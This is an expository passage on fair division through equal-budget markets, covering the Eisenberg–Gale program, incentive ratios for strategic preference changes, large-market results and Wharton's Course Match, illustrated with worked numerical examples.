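The floor also depends on who counts as a claimant. Suppose one of two claimants splits into two with the same values. If the new claimants share the original's budget, together they can get what the original would have got, a property that Xu and colleagues call buyer-splitting invariance. But if the arranger gives each of them a full budget, the other claimant's guarantee falls from half of everything to a third. The arranger therefore needs a way to assign budgets that claimants can't exploit by splitting.

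### The Eisenberg–Gale program

Another method calculates the division without searching for prices. It began as a way to combine opinions about horse races. *Racetrack Betting and Consensus of Subjective Probabilities* (2012) traces it to a 1959 paper by Edmund Eisenberg and David Gale on pari-mutuel betting, where the odds depend on how much money people bet on each horse. In the market version, resources replace horses, and prices replace the probabilities that the betting implies.

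The Eisenberg–Gale program is to choose the division that maximizes

B₁·log u₁ + B₂·log u₂ + … + Bₙ·log uₙ,

where Bᵢ is claimant i's budget and uᵢ its utility, without handing out more of any resource than there is. With equal budgets, this is the same as maximizing the product of the utilities, and therefore Nash welfare, which is their geometric mean.

Prices can be derived from the program's solution, although the program itself doesn't include them. If values are linear, claimant i gets vᵢⱼ points of utility from each unit of resource j. Giving the claimant slightly more of that resource raises the sum at a rate of Bᵢ·vᵢⱼ/uᵢ per unit. At the maximum, each resource goes only to claimants for whom this rate is highest, because otherwise moving a little of it to a claimant with a higher rate would raise the sum. This highest rate, pⱼ, serves as the resource's price.

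Any claimant that receives some of resource j then gets vᵢⱼ/pⱼ = uᵢ/Bᵢ points per token from it, and no other resource would give it more. Since pⱼ = Bᵢ·vᵢⱼ/uᵢ for everything in the claimant's bundle, the bundle's total price is Bᵢ/uᵢ times its utility uᵢ, which equals Bᵢ. Each claimant therefore spends its whole budget on the resources that give it the most points per token, and everything sells, as in the market.

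This holds for the stars. The rate for near stars is 12 for both claimants (100 × 9/75 for the first and 100 × 6/50 for the second). The rate for far stars is about 1.3 for the first claimant and 8 for the second, so the second gets all of them at a price of 8.

Xu and colleagues give a version of this proof, and also show that equilibrium prices and utilities are unique in a linear market. There may be several equilibrium allocations, but each claimant gets the same utility in all of them, so the arranger cannot favor anyone by choosing among them.

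The same result holds for any utility function that is homogeneous of degree one, meaning that doubling a bundle doubles its utility. The Cobb-Douglas functions above have this property because their exponents add up to 1.

### Intensity and attitude to risk

Maximizing a product of utilities leads to budgets that do not depend on preferences here, although the Nash bargaining solution also maximizes such a product and rewarded a claimant for changing its attitude to risk. The results differ because the arranger measures utility on a different scale in each case.

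Multiplying a claimant's utility by a constant does not change the division under either rule. The same division maximizes the product of utilities, and in the market the claimant prefers the same bundles at the same prices.

Raising a claimant's utility u to a power r, however, has the same effect in the program as multiplying its budget by r, because the logarithm of u^r is r·log u. If the first claimant in the Cobb-Douglas example now has the square root of its former utility, it ranks all bundles as before but is more averse to risk. When the arranger puts this function into the program, the claimant's weight falls from 1/2 to 1/4, and it receives a seventh of x and three fifths of y. On the original scale, this bundle is worth about 0.419, well below the floor of 0.5. The claimant would gain about 36 percent by becoming less averse to risk again.

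The formula a/(a+b) from the one-unit example has the same explanation. Claimants with utilities x^a and (1−x)^b get what they would buy with budgets of a and b.

The market avoids this problem because it depends only on how claimants rank bundles, and the square root doesn't change any ranking. An arranger who wants to use the program must first represent each claimant's preferences with a utility function that doubles when the bundle doubles. For a Cobb-Douglas claimant, that means rescaling the exponents so they add up to 1. The claimant's attitude to risk then has no effect on its share.

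Some preferences have no such scale. For example, a claimant might spend its budget in different proportions if it had more tokens, perhaps because it wants water before anything else. Maximizing Nash welfare and running an equal-budget market can then give different results. According to *Approximating Competitive Equilibrium by Nash Welfare* (2024), maximizing Nash welfare has the advantage of giving each claimant a single, efficiently computable level of utility, while the market may have several equilibria that treat the claimants very differently. But a market equilibrium is always free of envy, and an allocation that maximizes Nash welfare may not be.

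The market seems the better defense against strategic changes of values, since the floor holds in all of its equilibria. But if there are several equilibria, the arranger needs a way to choose among them that does not reward particular values.

### Dividing a continuous resource

Every meter of a coastline may differ from the next, and land does not come divided into identical lots. In *Fair division of a measurable space* (1985), Dietrich Weller proved that such a resource still has an efficient and envy-free division. As Gao and Kroer explain, Weller also showed that the pieces can be priced equally so that each claimant likes its own piece at least as much as anything else it could afford. Gao and Kroer extended the result to unequal budgets.

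Two claimants with equal budgets divide a strip of land one kilometer long. One claimant's value per meter is highest at the western end and falls steadily to zero at the eastern end, and the other's does the opposite. Each buys the half it values more, which gives it three quarters of the value it places on the whole strip. The price of each plot is its owner's budget multiplied by the plot's share of the value of everything that owner buys, so land at either end costs twice as much per meter as land in the middle, where the two claimants' values are closest.

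### When no prices clear the market

The method needs resources that can be divided. If two claimants with one token each want the same indivisible painting, no price clears the market, because both try to buy it at any price up to one token and neither can afford it above that. Xu and colleagues describe a partial remedy from the economist Eric Budish, who was studying how business schools assign places in courses. If budgets differ very slightly, there are always prices that come close to clearing the market, and the bound on the error does not grow with the number of claimants. But with a single painting, a claimant with 1.01 tokens gets it and a claimant with one token gets nothing, so the arranger must not let preferences decide who gets the extra hundredth of a token.

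Clearing prices may also fail to exist if claimants prefer extremes to mixtures. Suppose two claimants share four near stars and two far ones, and each can run a colony in only one place, so that its utility is the larger of its two holdings. If one kind of star is cheaper, both claimants want only that kind. If the prices are equal, each claimant wants three stars of a single kind, but three near and three far would require one more far star than there is, and six near would require two more near stars. No efficient division is free of envy here, because efficiency requires giving one claimant all four near stars and the other only the two far ones. Thomson's survey explains that the usual existence proofs exclude such cases by assuming convex preferences, under which a mixture of two equally good bundles is at least as good as either.

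Markets can also fail to clear when some claimants have all they want, at least when claimants' income is the market value of resources they already hold. *Stronger core results with multidimensional prices* (2026) gives an example with three claimants, in which one needs only a single unit of one good and leaves part of its income unspent. The other two then can't afford what remains. Giving them the unspent income as a dividend, a third of a unit each, solves the problem in this example, but in other cases even this does not produce an equilibrium. The dividend also makes budgets depend on preferences again, since its size depends on how easily the other claimants are satisfied.

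With a fixed number of tokens, the arranger can often avoid dividends by letting prices fall until the remaining claimants can buy what is left. The floor still holds, because the prices then add up to less than the total budget, so an equal split costs less than one budget. To keep the division efficient, the arranger has to give each satisfied claimant the cheapest bundle that satisfies it, because such a claimant loses nothing by taking resources it has no use for.

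## How much can one agent still gain by changing its values to move prices?

In an equal-budget market, a claimant's spending helps set the prices, so a change in its preferences also changes what its tokens can buy (the price effect). If a claimant comes to want a contested resource more, the price rises and the others can afford less of it. If it seems to want its favorite resource less, that resource gets cheaper.

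Both things happen in the Cobb-Douglas example from the last section, where the first claimant has exponents of 1/4 on x and 3/4 on y, the second has the reverse, and each has a utility of 0.570. Chen and colleagues work out what happens if the first claimant acts on exponents of 1/2 and 1/2 while the second stays the same. The first now splits its budget of 1/2 evenly. The second still spends 3/8 on x and 1/8 on y, so the prices move from 1/2 each to 5/8 and 3/8. The first claimant gets 2/5 of x and 2/3 of y, which by its original values is worth

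(2/5)^(1/4) · (2/3)^(3/4) ≈ 0.587.

That is a gain of about 3 percent. The second claimant's utility falls from 0.570 to about 0.518.

### Why a small change pays

If the first claimant moves a tiny amount d of its spending from y to x, the price of y falls by d and the price of x rises by d. The claimant was buying 3/4 of y and 1/4 of x, so its old bundle becomes cheaper by 3d/4 − d/4, or d/2. Its new mix is slightly worse, but for a very small d this hardly matters, because the last token it spent on each resource bought the same benefit. As d grows, the loss from the worse mix eventually equals the saving.

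To find the best change, let a be the exponent on x that the claimant acts on. Its spending is then a/2 on x and (1−a)/2 on y, and dividing by the prices gives

x = 4a/(4a+3) and y = 4(1−a)/(5−4a).

The claimant wants to maximize its original utility, or equivalently (1/4)·ln x + (3/4)·ln y. Setting the derivative to zero gives a(4a+3) = (1−a)(5−4a). The squared terms cancel, so the best exponent is a = 5/12. The prices are then 7/12 and 5/12, and the claimant gets 5/14 of x and 7/10 of y. By its original utility, this is worth about 0.592, which is 3.8 percent more than it had at first. The second claimant ends up with 0.531.

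Any exponent between 1/4 and about 0.59, not just 5/12, leaves the claimant better off than its original one. But if it adopts the second claimant's exponent of 3/4, both buy half of everything and its utility is only 0.5.

### Moving toward the other claimants' tastes

In the one-unit example of the first section, a claimant could gain by raising its exponent without knowing anything about its opponent. In a market, it has to know something about what the others want. Suppose the second claimant's exponents were 1/10 on x and 9/10 on y, so that it wanted y even more than the first claimant does. If the first claimant acted on its original values, it would get about 71 percent of x and 45 percent of y, for a utility of 0.509. If it acted on exponents of 1/2 and 1/2, its utility would fall to 0.441, below the floor of 0.5. It would have to shift its spending toward y to gain anything.

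In both versions, the claimant gains by moving its preferences part of the way toward the other's. It then spends less on whichever resource it buys the larger part of, which lowers that resource's price.

With linear values, a buyer can gain by pretending to prefer the good it likes less. Adsul, Babu and colleagues (2010), in *Nash Equilibria in Fisher Market*, consider a market with one unit of each of two goods and two buyers with 10 tokens each. The first buyer values the goods at 10 and 3, and the second at 3 and 10. If both are honest, each good costs 10 tokens and each buyer gets its favorite, for a utility of 10. If the first buyer pretends that its values are 5 and 15, the prices become 5 and 15. It then buys all of its favorite for 5 tokens and a third of the other good with the remaining 5, for a utility of 11. The second buyer's 10 tokens now buy only two thirds of its favorite,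 so its utility falls to 6.67.

Complete imitation gains the first buyer slightly more. If it claims values of 3 and 10, the prices are about 4.6 and 15.4, and it can get a utility of 11.05. That leaves the second buyer with 6.5, the lowest the first buyer can push it.

### The incentive ratio

Chen, Deng and Zhang introduced the incentive ratio in *How Profitable are Strategic Behaviors in a Market?* to measure how much a claimant can gain in this way. A rule's incentive ratio is the largest factor by which a claimant can multiply its utility, in any possible case, by acting on false or altered preferences while everyone else's preferences stay the same. Utility is judged by the claimant's original preferences. A truthful rule therefore has a ratio of 1. In the running example, the best change multiplies the first claimant's utility by about 1.04.

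For markets with fixed budgets, Chen and colleagues found that the ratio depends on what kind of values the claimants have:

| Values | Highest incentive ratio |
|---|---|
| Substitutes: when one resource gets more expensive, nobody buys less of the others | 2 |
| Cobb-Douglas | e^(1/e), about 1.445 |
| Strict complements: resources are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes | 2 |

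These limits hold for unequal budgets as well as equal ones.

### Why substitutes never allow more than a doubling

The proof for substitutes compares what the claimant's bundles would cost at the prices that held before it changed its preferences. Let B be its budget and u its original utility.

1. With linear values, each token originally bought the claimant u/B points of utility, and no token could have bought more. A bundle worth more than 2u would therefore have cost more than 2B at the old prices. Chen and colleagues show that a similar argument works for any concave utility function, under which mixing two bundles is at least as good as the average of having one or the other. So it is enough to prove that the new bundle would have cost at most 2B at the old prices.

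2. Some resources in the new bundle have prices that stayed the same or rose. The claimant can't have spent more than B on them at the new prices, so they would have cost at most B at the old ones.

3. The other resources became cheaper. Say their prices fell by a total of D. The other claimants' preferences haven't changed, and with substitutes they spend at least as much as before on resources that get cheaper. But total spending on these resources fell by D, so the claimant that changed must have cut its own spending on them by at least D. Pricing its new holdings at the old prices adds back at most D, because nobody can hold more than all of a resource. These holdings would therefore have cost no more than the claimant originally spent on such resources, which was at most B.

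The last two amounts sum to at most 2B. A claimant could double its utility only by getting everything it used to have for almost nothing, then spending its whole budget on something just as good.

In the running example, the claimant falls far short of this. Its best new bundle would have cost about 0.529 at the old prices, or 1.06 times its budget.

Chen and colleagues also prove a tighter limit for substitutes when utility functions are homogeneous of degree one, as linear ones are. The ratio is then at most 2 minus the claimant's share of all the tokens. A claimant with a large budget already gets much of what is available, so it has less to gain. With equal budgets, the limit rises as more claimants join, from 1.5 for two to 1.9 for ten and 1.99 for a hundred. The result doesn't show how often claimants get close to the limit.

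### How close a claimant can get

Chen and colleagues show that the limit of 2 can't be lowered, using an example where one claimant has a tiny fraction of the money. The example can be adapted to n claimants with equal budgets of 1/n, who share one unit of each of two resources. One claimant values the resources at 1/n and 1−1/n, and all the others value them at 1/n² and 1−1/n². The market clears at prices of 1/n and 1−1/n. The first claimant buys all of the first resource, the others buy the second, and the first claimant's utility is 1/n.

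If the first claimant then imitates the others, the prices become 1/n² and 1−1/n². It can buy the whole of the first resource for 1/n² and spend the rest of its budget on 1/(n+1) of the second. By its original values, this bundle is worth

1/n + (1−1/n)/(n+1) = 2/(n+1).

Imitation has multiplied its utility by 2n/(n+1), which is 4/3 for two claimants and about 1.98 for a hundred.

This depends on how the arranger breaks ties. When the claimant imitates the others exactly, everyone is willing to buy either resource at the new prices, so many divisions clear the market. One of them gives each claimant 1/n of both resources, which leaves the imitator with no gain. The incentive ratio assumes that the most favorable division is chosen, but Adsul and colleagues show that a claimant can get almost the same result without depending on the tie-break, by exaggerating slightly.

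Suppose there are two claimants. The first values the resources at 0.5 and 0.5, and the second values them at 0.25 and 0.75. If the first acts on values of 0.26 and 0.74, those values become the prices, and the second claimant wants none of the first resource. The first claimant gets all of that resource and about a third of the other, for a utility of 0.662. Copying the second claimant's values exactly would give it 0.667 if ties were broken in its favor, and acting on its original values would give it 0.5.

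*Incentive Analysis of Collusion in Fair Division* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) gives a simpler example with an even larger gain. Suppose n claimants with equal budgets share n plots of land. One claimant values all the plots equally. The others have no use for plot 1 but value the rest equally. The first claimant spends its whole budget on plot 1, and the others share the remaining plots. Now suppose the first claimant appears to lose interest in plot 1. The price of that plot drops to zero, and the claimant's budget buys (n−1)/n of a plot from the rest. If it also receives plot 1, which nobody else wants, it has 2−1/n plots instead of one. It can ensure that it gets plot 1 by showing very slight interest in it.

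For two claimants, this is an increase of 50 percent, the most that the tighter limit allows. The limit can also be reached for any number of claimants n, so 2−1/n is the exact incentive ratio with linear values and equal budgets.

### Cobb-Douglas values and complements

Claimants with Cobb-Douglas values can't double their utility in this way, because the others never move money from one resource to another. To get r times as much of a resource, a claimant must spend at least r times as much on it. If the claimant's original exponent for that resource is α, it was already spending a fraction α of its budget there, so r can be at most 1/α. Having r times as much of the resource multiplies the claimant's utility by r^α, which is therefore at most (1/α)^α. This bound is largest when α = 1/e, where it equals e^(1/e), or about 1.44. Chen and colleagues prove that a claimant can't exceed this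 by increasing its holdings of several resources at once.

To get close to the limit, a claimant needs another resource that it can keep nearly all of while spending very little on it. Suppose it originally spends 37 percent of its budget on a contested resource and 63 percent on one that hardly anybody else wants. A hundred others have the same budget, and each spends all but a millionth of that budget on the contested resource. If the claimant raises its spending on the contested resource to 99 percent, it gets about 2.7 times as much of that resource and still keeps 99 percent of the other. Its utility rises by about 43 percent.

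With strict complements, a claimant can gain by seeming to need more of a resource than it does. In an equal-budget version of an example from Chen and colleagues, there is one unit each of x and y. The first claimant needs 2/3 of a unit of x and 1/3 of a unit of y for each point of utility, and the second needs the reverse. If both are honest, each has a utility of 1. Suppose the first now acts as if each point took 3/4 of a unit of x and 1/2 of a unit of y. Then only the shortage of y limits either claimant, so the price of x drops to zero. The first claimant gets 3/4 of the x and 1/2 of the y, which raises its real utility to 1.125. It has no use for 1/8 of a unit of the y it receives, while the second claimant, which needs that y, has its utility fall from 1 to 0.75.

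Most of the first claimant's gain comes from getting its favorite for free, as in the plots example. Chen and colleagues also show that the worst case for complements does not depend on the number of claimants or resources.

### Cases without a limit

The limit of 2 can fail when people need a certain amount of something urgently and care much less about having more. Chen and colleagues describe such a market, in which one claimant has a small share of the money. For example, suppose a hundred claimants have one token each, and there is one unit each of water and land. The first claimant values both at 50 points per unit. The others together need about 99.5 percent of the water. They value water 199 times as much as land until they have that amount, and value the two equally after that.

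If the first claimant acts on its original values, water and land cost 50 tokens per unit each. The others can cover their needs with about half of their money, and they spend the rest on whatever is left. The first claimant's token buys a fiftieth of a unit, worth 1 point to it. But if the first claimant acts as if it too valued water 199 times as much as land, the market can clear with water at 99.5 tokens and land at half a token. The others' 99 tokens are then just enough for the water they need, and the first claimant can buy all of the land for half a token, which is worth at least 50 points to it. Its score is then at least 50 times higher, and this factor grows without limit as the number of claimants increases.

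This example uses the most favorable way of clearing the market, and the first claimant has to know exactly how much water the others need. Still, needs that taper off sharply are common, so the limit of 2 may not hold where such needs matter.

Maximizing Nash welfare, which can give a different division for such preferences, avoids this problem. Aziz, Lederer and Vollen (2026), in *Approximate Strategyproofness in Approval-based Budget Division*, prove that the incentive ratio of the Nash-welfare rule is 2 for all concave utility functions. They study shared projects, where everyone benefits from what goes to a project they like, but their proof needs only concave utilities and outcomes that can be mixed, so it also works for private bundles. An arranger who expects urgent needs may have to choose between this limit and the market's guarantees against envy and against attempts to profit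 from a change in attitude to risk.

The limit on what an agent can gain by changing its values can also disappear if budgets aren't fixed. *The Incentive Ratio in Exchange Economies* (Polak, 2016) studies claimants who bring resources instead of tokens. Each one's budget is the market value of what it brought, so it depends on preferences. Suppose the first claimant owns all of x and wants x and y equally, while the second owns all of y and spends only 2 percent of its income on x. If both act on their original Cobb-Douglas values, the first ends up with half of x and 2 percent of y, for a utility of 0.1. If the first acts as if it wanted only x, the price of y can fall to zero. The second then has no income, and the first ends up with everything, for a utility of 1.

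That tenfold gain requires a price of exactly zero. If the first claimant keeps spending anything on y, it can gain at most about 41 percent. Polak also shows that if everyone starts with a little of everything and somebody always wants each resource, the ratio for Cobb-Douglas values is no more than the number of resources. Even under these conditions, a claimant in an example with three resources gains about 50 percent, more than the 44.5 percent maximum under fixed budgets.

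### Land, and groups that change together

When the resource is continuous, such as a strip of land, a claimant can misstate where its value changes as well as how much it values each part. *The Incentive Guarantees Behind Nash Welfare in Divisible Resources Allocation* (Bei, Tao and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with two claimants. The first prefers the left half of the strip, and the second values every part equally. If the first claimant says it also values every part equally, the arranger no longer has a reason to treat the halves as separate resources. If the first claimant also knows that the arranger breaks ties by giving it the leftmost piece, it gains by lying.

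Bei and colleagues prove that the incentive ratio is still 2. Suppose the claimant gets a piece of land by misreporting. Part of that piece, worth half as much to the claimant as the whole, is land they could have received by reporting honestly if the rest of the piece had not existed. Adding the rest back never leaves anyone worse off under this rule, so by reporting honestly the claimant gets at least half the value they would get by misreporting.

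Several claimants may also change their preferences together. Huang and colleagues prove that for linear values and equal budgets, they cannot all more than double their utility. But one member of a group of c claimants can multiply its utility by almost c+1 if the others only need to end up no worse off. In the example of the plots, the group would make a set of unwanted plots free and let one member take nearly all the benefit. The group would need a way to repay the members who give up their part of the benefit.

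*Incentives for Strategic Behavior in Fisher Market Games* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2016) gives another limit on a group's gain, a factor of 1/(1−s), where s is the group's largest share of any resource. If the group never gets more than a tenth of any resource, it can gain at most about 11 percent.

### What simulations found

The examples that come close to the limits use carefully chosen values. Chen and colleagues therefore ran simulations with random budgets and preferences, for linear values, Cobb-Douglas values and strict complements. The markets had 10, 20 or 30 buyers and between 10 and 100 goods. For each combination, they generated 100 markets and tried 1,000 random misreports by one buyer in each. In some markets, none of the misreports helped the buyer. The largest gain they found was 15 percent.

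The simulations show that a buyer has little to gain from changing its stated values at random, but they probably understate what it could gain by calculating which values to state. A misreport in a market with 100 goods consists of 100 numbers, and a thousand random attempts are unlikely to come close to the best combination.

Aziz and colleagues simulated votes on how to divide a budget among ten shared projects and searched for the best misreport. Each voter approves or disapproves of each project, and the rule maximizes Nash welfare. With 100 voters, at least one could gain by lying in practically every case. The voter with the most to gain could increase its utility by 11 to 18 percent on average, depending on how the simulation generated preferences, and the largest gains were typically around 50 percent.

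Those figures are for the best-placed voter, so an ordinary voter would gain less. They also come from a setting where nobody can keep a project to themselves, and gains may differ in a market for private bundles. But they suggest that somebody who knows everyone's preferences and can work out the best response could gain well over Chen and colleagues' 15 percent.

### Real changes of values

Most of this research is about misreports, but the upper limits also hold for real changes of values. The proof of the limit of 2 uses the claimant's original values and the others' preferences, and it works for any new values the claimant might adopt. The incentive ratio also counts a bundle at its full worth under the original values. A claimant whose values have really changed may use the bundle differently, which can only make it worth less under the original values.

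The large gains in these examples are less certain when an agent really changes its values, because the indifference that lowers a resource's price also gives the agent little reason to use it well. Suppose the claimant in the plots example really does lose interest in plot 1. It still gets the plot for next to nothing, but it may leave the land idle. It would then have only (n−1)/n of a plot in use, less than the whole plot it would have had without changing.

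An agent that changes its values is more likely to keep the gain when simply receiving a resource serves its original values. Suppose the claimants in the running example are conservation groups, x is wetland and y is forest, and each group protects whatever it gets. If the first group really comes to care somewhat more about wetland, with an exponent of 5/12, it will still protect all the forest it receives. Its gain by its original values is then 3.8 percent, the same as if it had only pretended to change.

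A delegate can bring its employer the full gain from a misreport. The delegate chooses the bundle by its own values and gives it to the employer, who uses it for the original purpose.

A liar may have one more advantage if claimants can trade after the division. In the running example, after the first claimant acts on an exponent of 5/12, it could trade some of its x for some of the second claimant's y on terms that benefit both, judging the first claimant's benefit by its original values. A liar would welcome this trade, although proposing it might expose the lie, while a claimant whose values had really changed would see no benefit in it. The incentive ratio leaves out such later trades, so the limit of 2 does not cover them.

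Real changes are also harder to get right. An agent that lies can state values of 0.26 and 0.74 and revise them if the others' preferences turn out to be different, but one that has really changed its values and misjudged the others may be stuck with values that leave it worse off than before. A modest gain like the one in the running example requires much less precision.

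## Does the gain disappear with many claimants, or when all of them adapt?

In the running example, the first claimant can gain 3.8 percent because it has half of all the money, so its spending strongly affects prices. Suppose there are ten claimants with its tastes, ten with the second claimant's, and ten units of each resource. If everyone acts on their original values, each claimant gets the same bundle as before and a utility of 0.570. If one member of the first group then changes its values to move prices, its best option is to raise its exponent on x from 0.25 to about 0.26, which increases its utility by only about 0.02 percent.

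With k claimants of each kind, a claimant who moves a small amount d of spending from y to x saves an amount proportional to d/k, but the worse mix causes a loss proportional to d². The best d is therefore proportional to 1/k, and the gain is proportional to 1/k².

### Copies of the same market

In *The Incentives for Price-Taking Behavior in Large Exchange Economies*, Postlewaite and Roberts (1976) proved a general result of this kind for markets where people bring resources and spend what those resources sell for. An equal-budget market is the special case where everyone brings an equal share of everything. As the number of people grows, the most that any one of them can gain by moving prices goes to zero, provided that one of two conditions holds. Either the market grows by adding exact copies of everyone and everything in it (replication), or it approaches a limit at which a tiny change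 in what people want can't make prices jump.

Replication greatly reduces the gain in the plots example from the last section, where a claimant nearly doubled its land by seeming to lose interest in a plot that nobody else wanted. Suppose everyone has one token and there are two copies of every claimant and plot, so a second claimant also wants plots of that kind. If the first seems to lose interest completely, the second buys both plots for half a token each, and the first gets no free land. The first can still gain by pretending to be less interested, but when there are many plots, its best gain is about 17 percent with two copies and less than 3 percent with ten.

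If the market grows in some other way, the gain can persist. *The Equilibrium Allocations of Walras and Lindahl Manipulation Games* (Thomson, 1979) reports that Postlewaite and Roberts themselves gave an example in which one person keeps a fixed gain however many others join. Each person's preferences in the example are ordinary, but the combination is unusual.

### Random preferences and worst cases

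Azevedo and Budish (2016), in *Strategy-proofness in the Large*, call a rule strategy-proof in the large if a claimant can expect to gain almost nothing by misreporting its preferences when it faces many others whose preferences are independent random draws. The draws can come from any distribution that gives every possible type of claimant some chance of appearing, and the list of types stays fixed as the market grows. Budish's approximate equal-budget market, which divides indivisible items using slightly unequal budgets, meets this definition.

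Azevedo and Budish's proof relies partly on freedom from envy. A claimant that acts on another type's preferences gets that type's bundle and slightly changes the overall mix of preferences that the arranger sees. In an envy-free division, the claimant gains nothing from getting the other bundle, because it doesn't prefer that bundle to its own. The effect of changing the mix fades as the number of claimants grows. Their bound on the gain is roughly proportional to the inverse square root of the number of claimants, or to the inverse fourth root if claimants may envy others who drew a better lottery number. Going from 100 claimants to 10,000 cuts the bound by a factor of about ten, or about three if such envy is allowed.

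This is compatible with the incentive ratio, whose worst case gets closer to 2 as more claimants join. That worst case assumes the others have whatever preferences would help the claimant most, while Azevedo and Budish average over random draws. The plots example works only if no other claimant has a use for plot 1. If each of 100 others has a one in ten chance of wanting such a plot, the chance that none of them does is about 1 in 38,000. Usually about ten of them will want it, and they will keep its price up when one claimant withdraws. The example with two resources and a gain of 2n/(n+1) also changes everyone's values each time a claimant joins, which a fixed list of types rules out.

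A rule can pass Azevedo and Budish's test even if, however many claimants there are, some combination of preferences would let somebody gain a lot. They assume that a claimant knows roughly what others want but not exactly who wants what. That seems reasonable for bidders in a large auction, but it is less reasonable for a moral movement whose rivals have published their doctrines, so the worst case still matters for such a movement.

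The gain may disappear even when the number of claimants is not very large. Azevedo and Budish cite studies of government bond auctions in which all winners pay the same price, so a bidder can gain only by moving that price. The studies found that bidders hardly bid below what the bonds were worth to them, even in auctions with as few as 13 bidders.

### Wharton's course market

The Wharton School, which has about 1,700 MBA students, has used an approximate equal-budget market to assign course places since 2013. *Course Match* (Budish, Cachon and colleagues, 2017) describes how it works. Students rate the courses, a computer searches for prices, and each student gets the best schedule their budget of tokens can buy. Second-year students have larger budgets than first-years, but students in either year can't change their budgets by wanting different courses.

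Before Course Match, Wharton held an auction in which students bid tokens for courses. A student who expected a course to be free was better off bidding almost nothing for it and saving the tokens for other courses, even though this had no effect on prices. Course Match removes this reason to misreport because it never charges a student more than the market price. A student can then gain only by changing the prices, and Wharton discouraged students from trying in its training slides: "You cannot influence the clearing price (you are only one of 1600 students)."

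Wharton surveyed its students in the auction's last year and again after the first year of Course Match. The share who gave one of the top two scores on a seven-point scale rose from 24 to 53 percent for the system's effectiveness, from 45 to 64 percent for satisfaction with their own schedule, and from 28 to 65 percent for fairness. None of these questions measured whether students had reported their preferences honestly, and a student who had gamed the system successfully would also have been satisfied. Budish and Kessler (2016), in *Can Market Participants Report their Preferences Accurately (Enough)?*, instead tested whether students who try to describe their real preferences can do so accurately.

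The theory supports Wharton's advice less than it might seem to. Budish, Gao and colleagues (2023) point out in *Practical algorithms and experimentally validated incentives for equilibrium-based fair division (A-CEEI)* that the guarantee for large markets requires far more students than types, where a type is a ranking of all possible schedules. The number of schedules grows exponentially with the number of courses, and the number of rankings grows exponentially with the number of schedules, so no real school has enough students.

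They therefore searched for profitable misreports, using data from three business schools with between 150 and 500 students each. They treated the submitted preferences as the students' real ones, and had a computer raise or lower a student's ratings one course at a time to see whether the student's schedule improved. At two of the schools, no test of the new market found more than one student who could gain, and the gains were under 1 percent. At the third, about 20 of 500 students could gain. Their average gain was 13.5 percent if they knew everyone else's preferences, and 7.4 percent if they knew only what sort of preferences to expect. For comparison, the researchers ran the same search on Harvard Business School's draft, where students take turns picking courses, and found between 63 and 117 students at each school who could gain, by 8 to 26 percent on average.

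The gains at the third school appear to have come from the budgets, which the researchers' new algorithm adjusted slightly to fill every course exactly. In one simplified case, Bob wants only the last seat in a popular computing course, but he pretends that his second choice is a cheap economics course that is already full. If he had tokens left over, he would take a seat there and overfill it. To prevent this, the algorithm sets the budgets so that Bob, rather than a rival who started with more tokens, can afford the computing course, which uses up his tokens. Bob's false preferences have increased his budget relative to his rival's, so the budgets now depend on preferences.

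After the researchers tightened the limits on these adjustments, only one student at the third school could still gain, by 0.02 percent. That is good evidence for the repaired version, but students could try more complicated misreports than the computer did. Two of the researchers are also founding directors of the company that sells the software. The older method, which sets budgets at random, was too slow to test.

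Adjusting budgets does not always create large gains. Highsmith (2026), in *Improving and Balancing Task Allocation with Market Design*, proposes a market for assigning foster-care cases that keeps the number of cases equal by giving a smaller budget to caseworkers who would end up with too many and a larger one to those who would end up with too few. Highsmith proves that as a random market grows, the chance that a caseworker can gain more than any fixed amount by misreporting goes to zero. But incentives to misreport may not fade if the market balances the difficulty of the cases instead of their number.

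### Blocs and joint changes

Having many claimants reduces the gain only if they decide separately. Suppose all ten members of the first group in the enlarged running example raise their exponent on x to 5/12. Prices then move exactly as they did with two claimants, and each member gains 3.8 percent. The same would happen with ten million on each side. If only half of the group changes, the best change is smaller, and each member that makes it gains about 0.7 percent.

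A group that only pretends to have changed its values would be hard to sustain, because each member would prefer to leave the pretending to the others. In a very large group, a member who acts on its original values while all the others act on an exponent of 5/12 gains about 10 percent, because it benefits from the cheaper y without buying a worse mix. This problem disappears if the members' values have really changed, because they now want the new mix. A single agent usually does better by faking a change than by making it, but for a bloc a real change may be the only one that lasts. A conservation movement could produce such a change by teaching its members to care more about wetland.

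Azevedo and Budish's result does not cover many claimants changing their values together, because it considers one claimant's change while everyone else's preferences remain independent draws. Members of a movement often get their values from the same teachers, so when the teaching changes, many of them spend their budgets differently.

Some of the divisions that this kind of market might settle have very few claimants. The galaxy deal in the first section had two, although each might have billions of followers. The limits for small markets apply to such cases. With two equal blocs and linear values, one bloc can gain at most 50 percent by changing its values while the other keeps its own.

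### When both claimants adapt

So far, only one side has changed its values. In the running example, the second claimant loses when the first moves its exponent on x to 5/12, and it has the same reason to adjust its own values. Its best reply is to put about 0.349 of its budget on y, the resource it values less, instead of 0.25. The first claimant then does best to reduce its exponent on x to about 0.373. If they continue taking turns, the first claimant's exponent on x and the second's exponent on y approach the same number.

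To find it, suppose the second claimant spends a fraction a of its budget on y and 1−a on x. If the first spends a fraction b on x, its bundle is

x = b/(b+1−a) and y = (1−b)/(1−b+a).

The first claimant chooses b to maximize (1/4)·ln x + (3/4)·ln y. In a symmetric equilibrium, its best choice of b is equal to a. Setting the derivative to zero at b = a gives

(1/4)·(1−a)/a = (3/4)·a/(1−a),

so (1−a)² = 3a² and a = 1/(1+√3), or about 0.366. The two changes cancel out in the prices, which return to 1/2 each. Each claimant now buys 0.366 of the resource it values less and 0.634 of the other, for a utility of about 0.553. That is 3 percent less than the 0.570 that both had before either of them changed.

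The example is a prisoner's dilemma. The table lists the first claimant's utility, then the second's. Adapting means spending 0.366 of the budget on the less valued resource.

| | Second keeps its values | Second adapts |
|---|---|---|
| First keeps its values | 0.570, 0.570 | 0.541, 0.590 |
| First adapts | 0.590, 0.541 | 0.553, 0.553 |

Each claimant does better by adapting, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither adapted. Here too, claimants who had only lied about their values could recover the loss by trading afterward, while those whose values had really changed would not want to trade.

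The loss also shrinks as the market grows. With ten claimants of each kind, everyone in a similar equilibrium spends about 0.26 of their budget on the less valued resource, and each loses about 0.02 percent.

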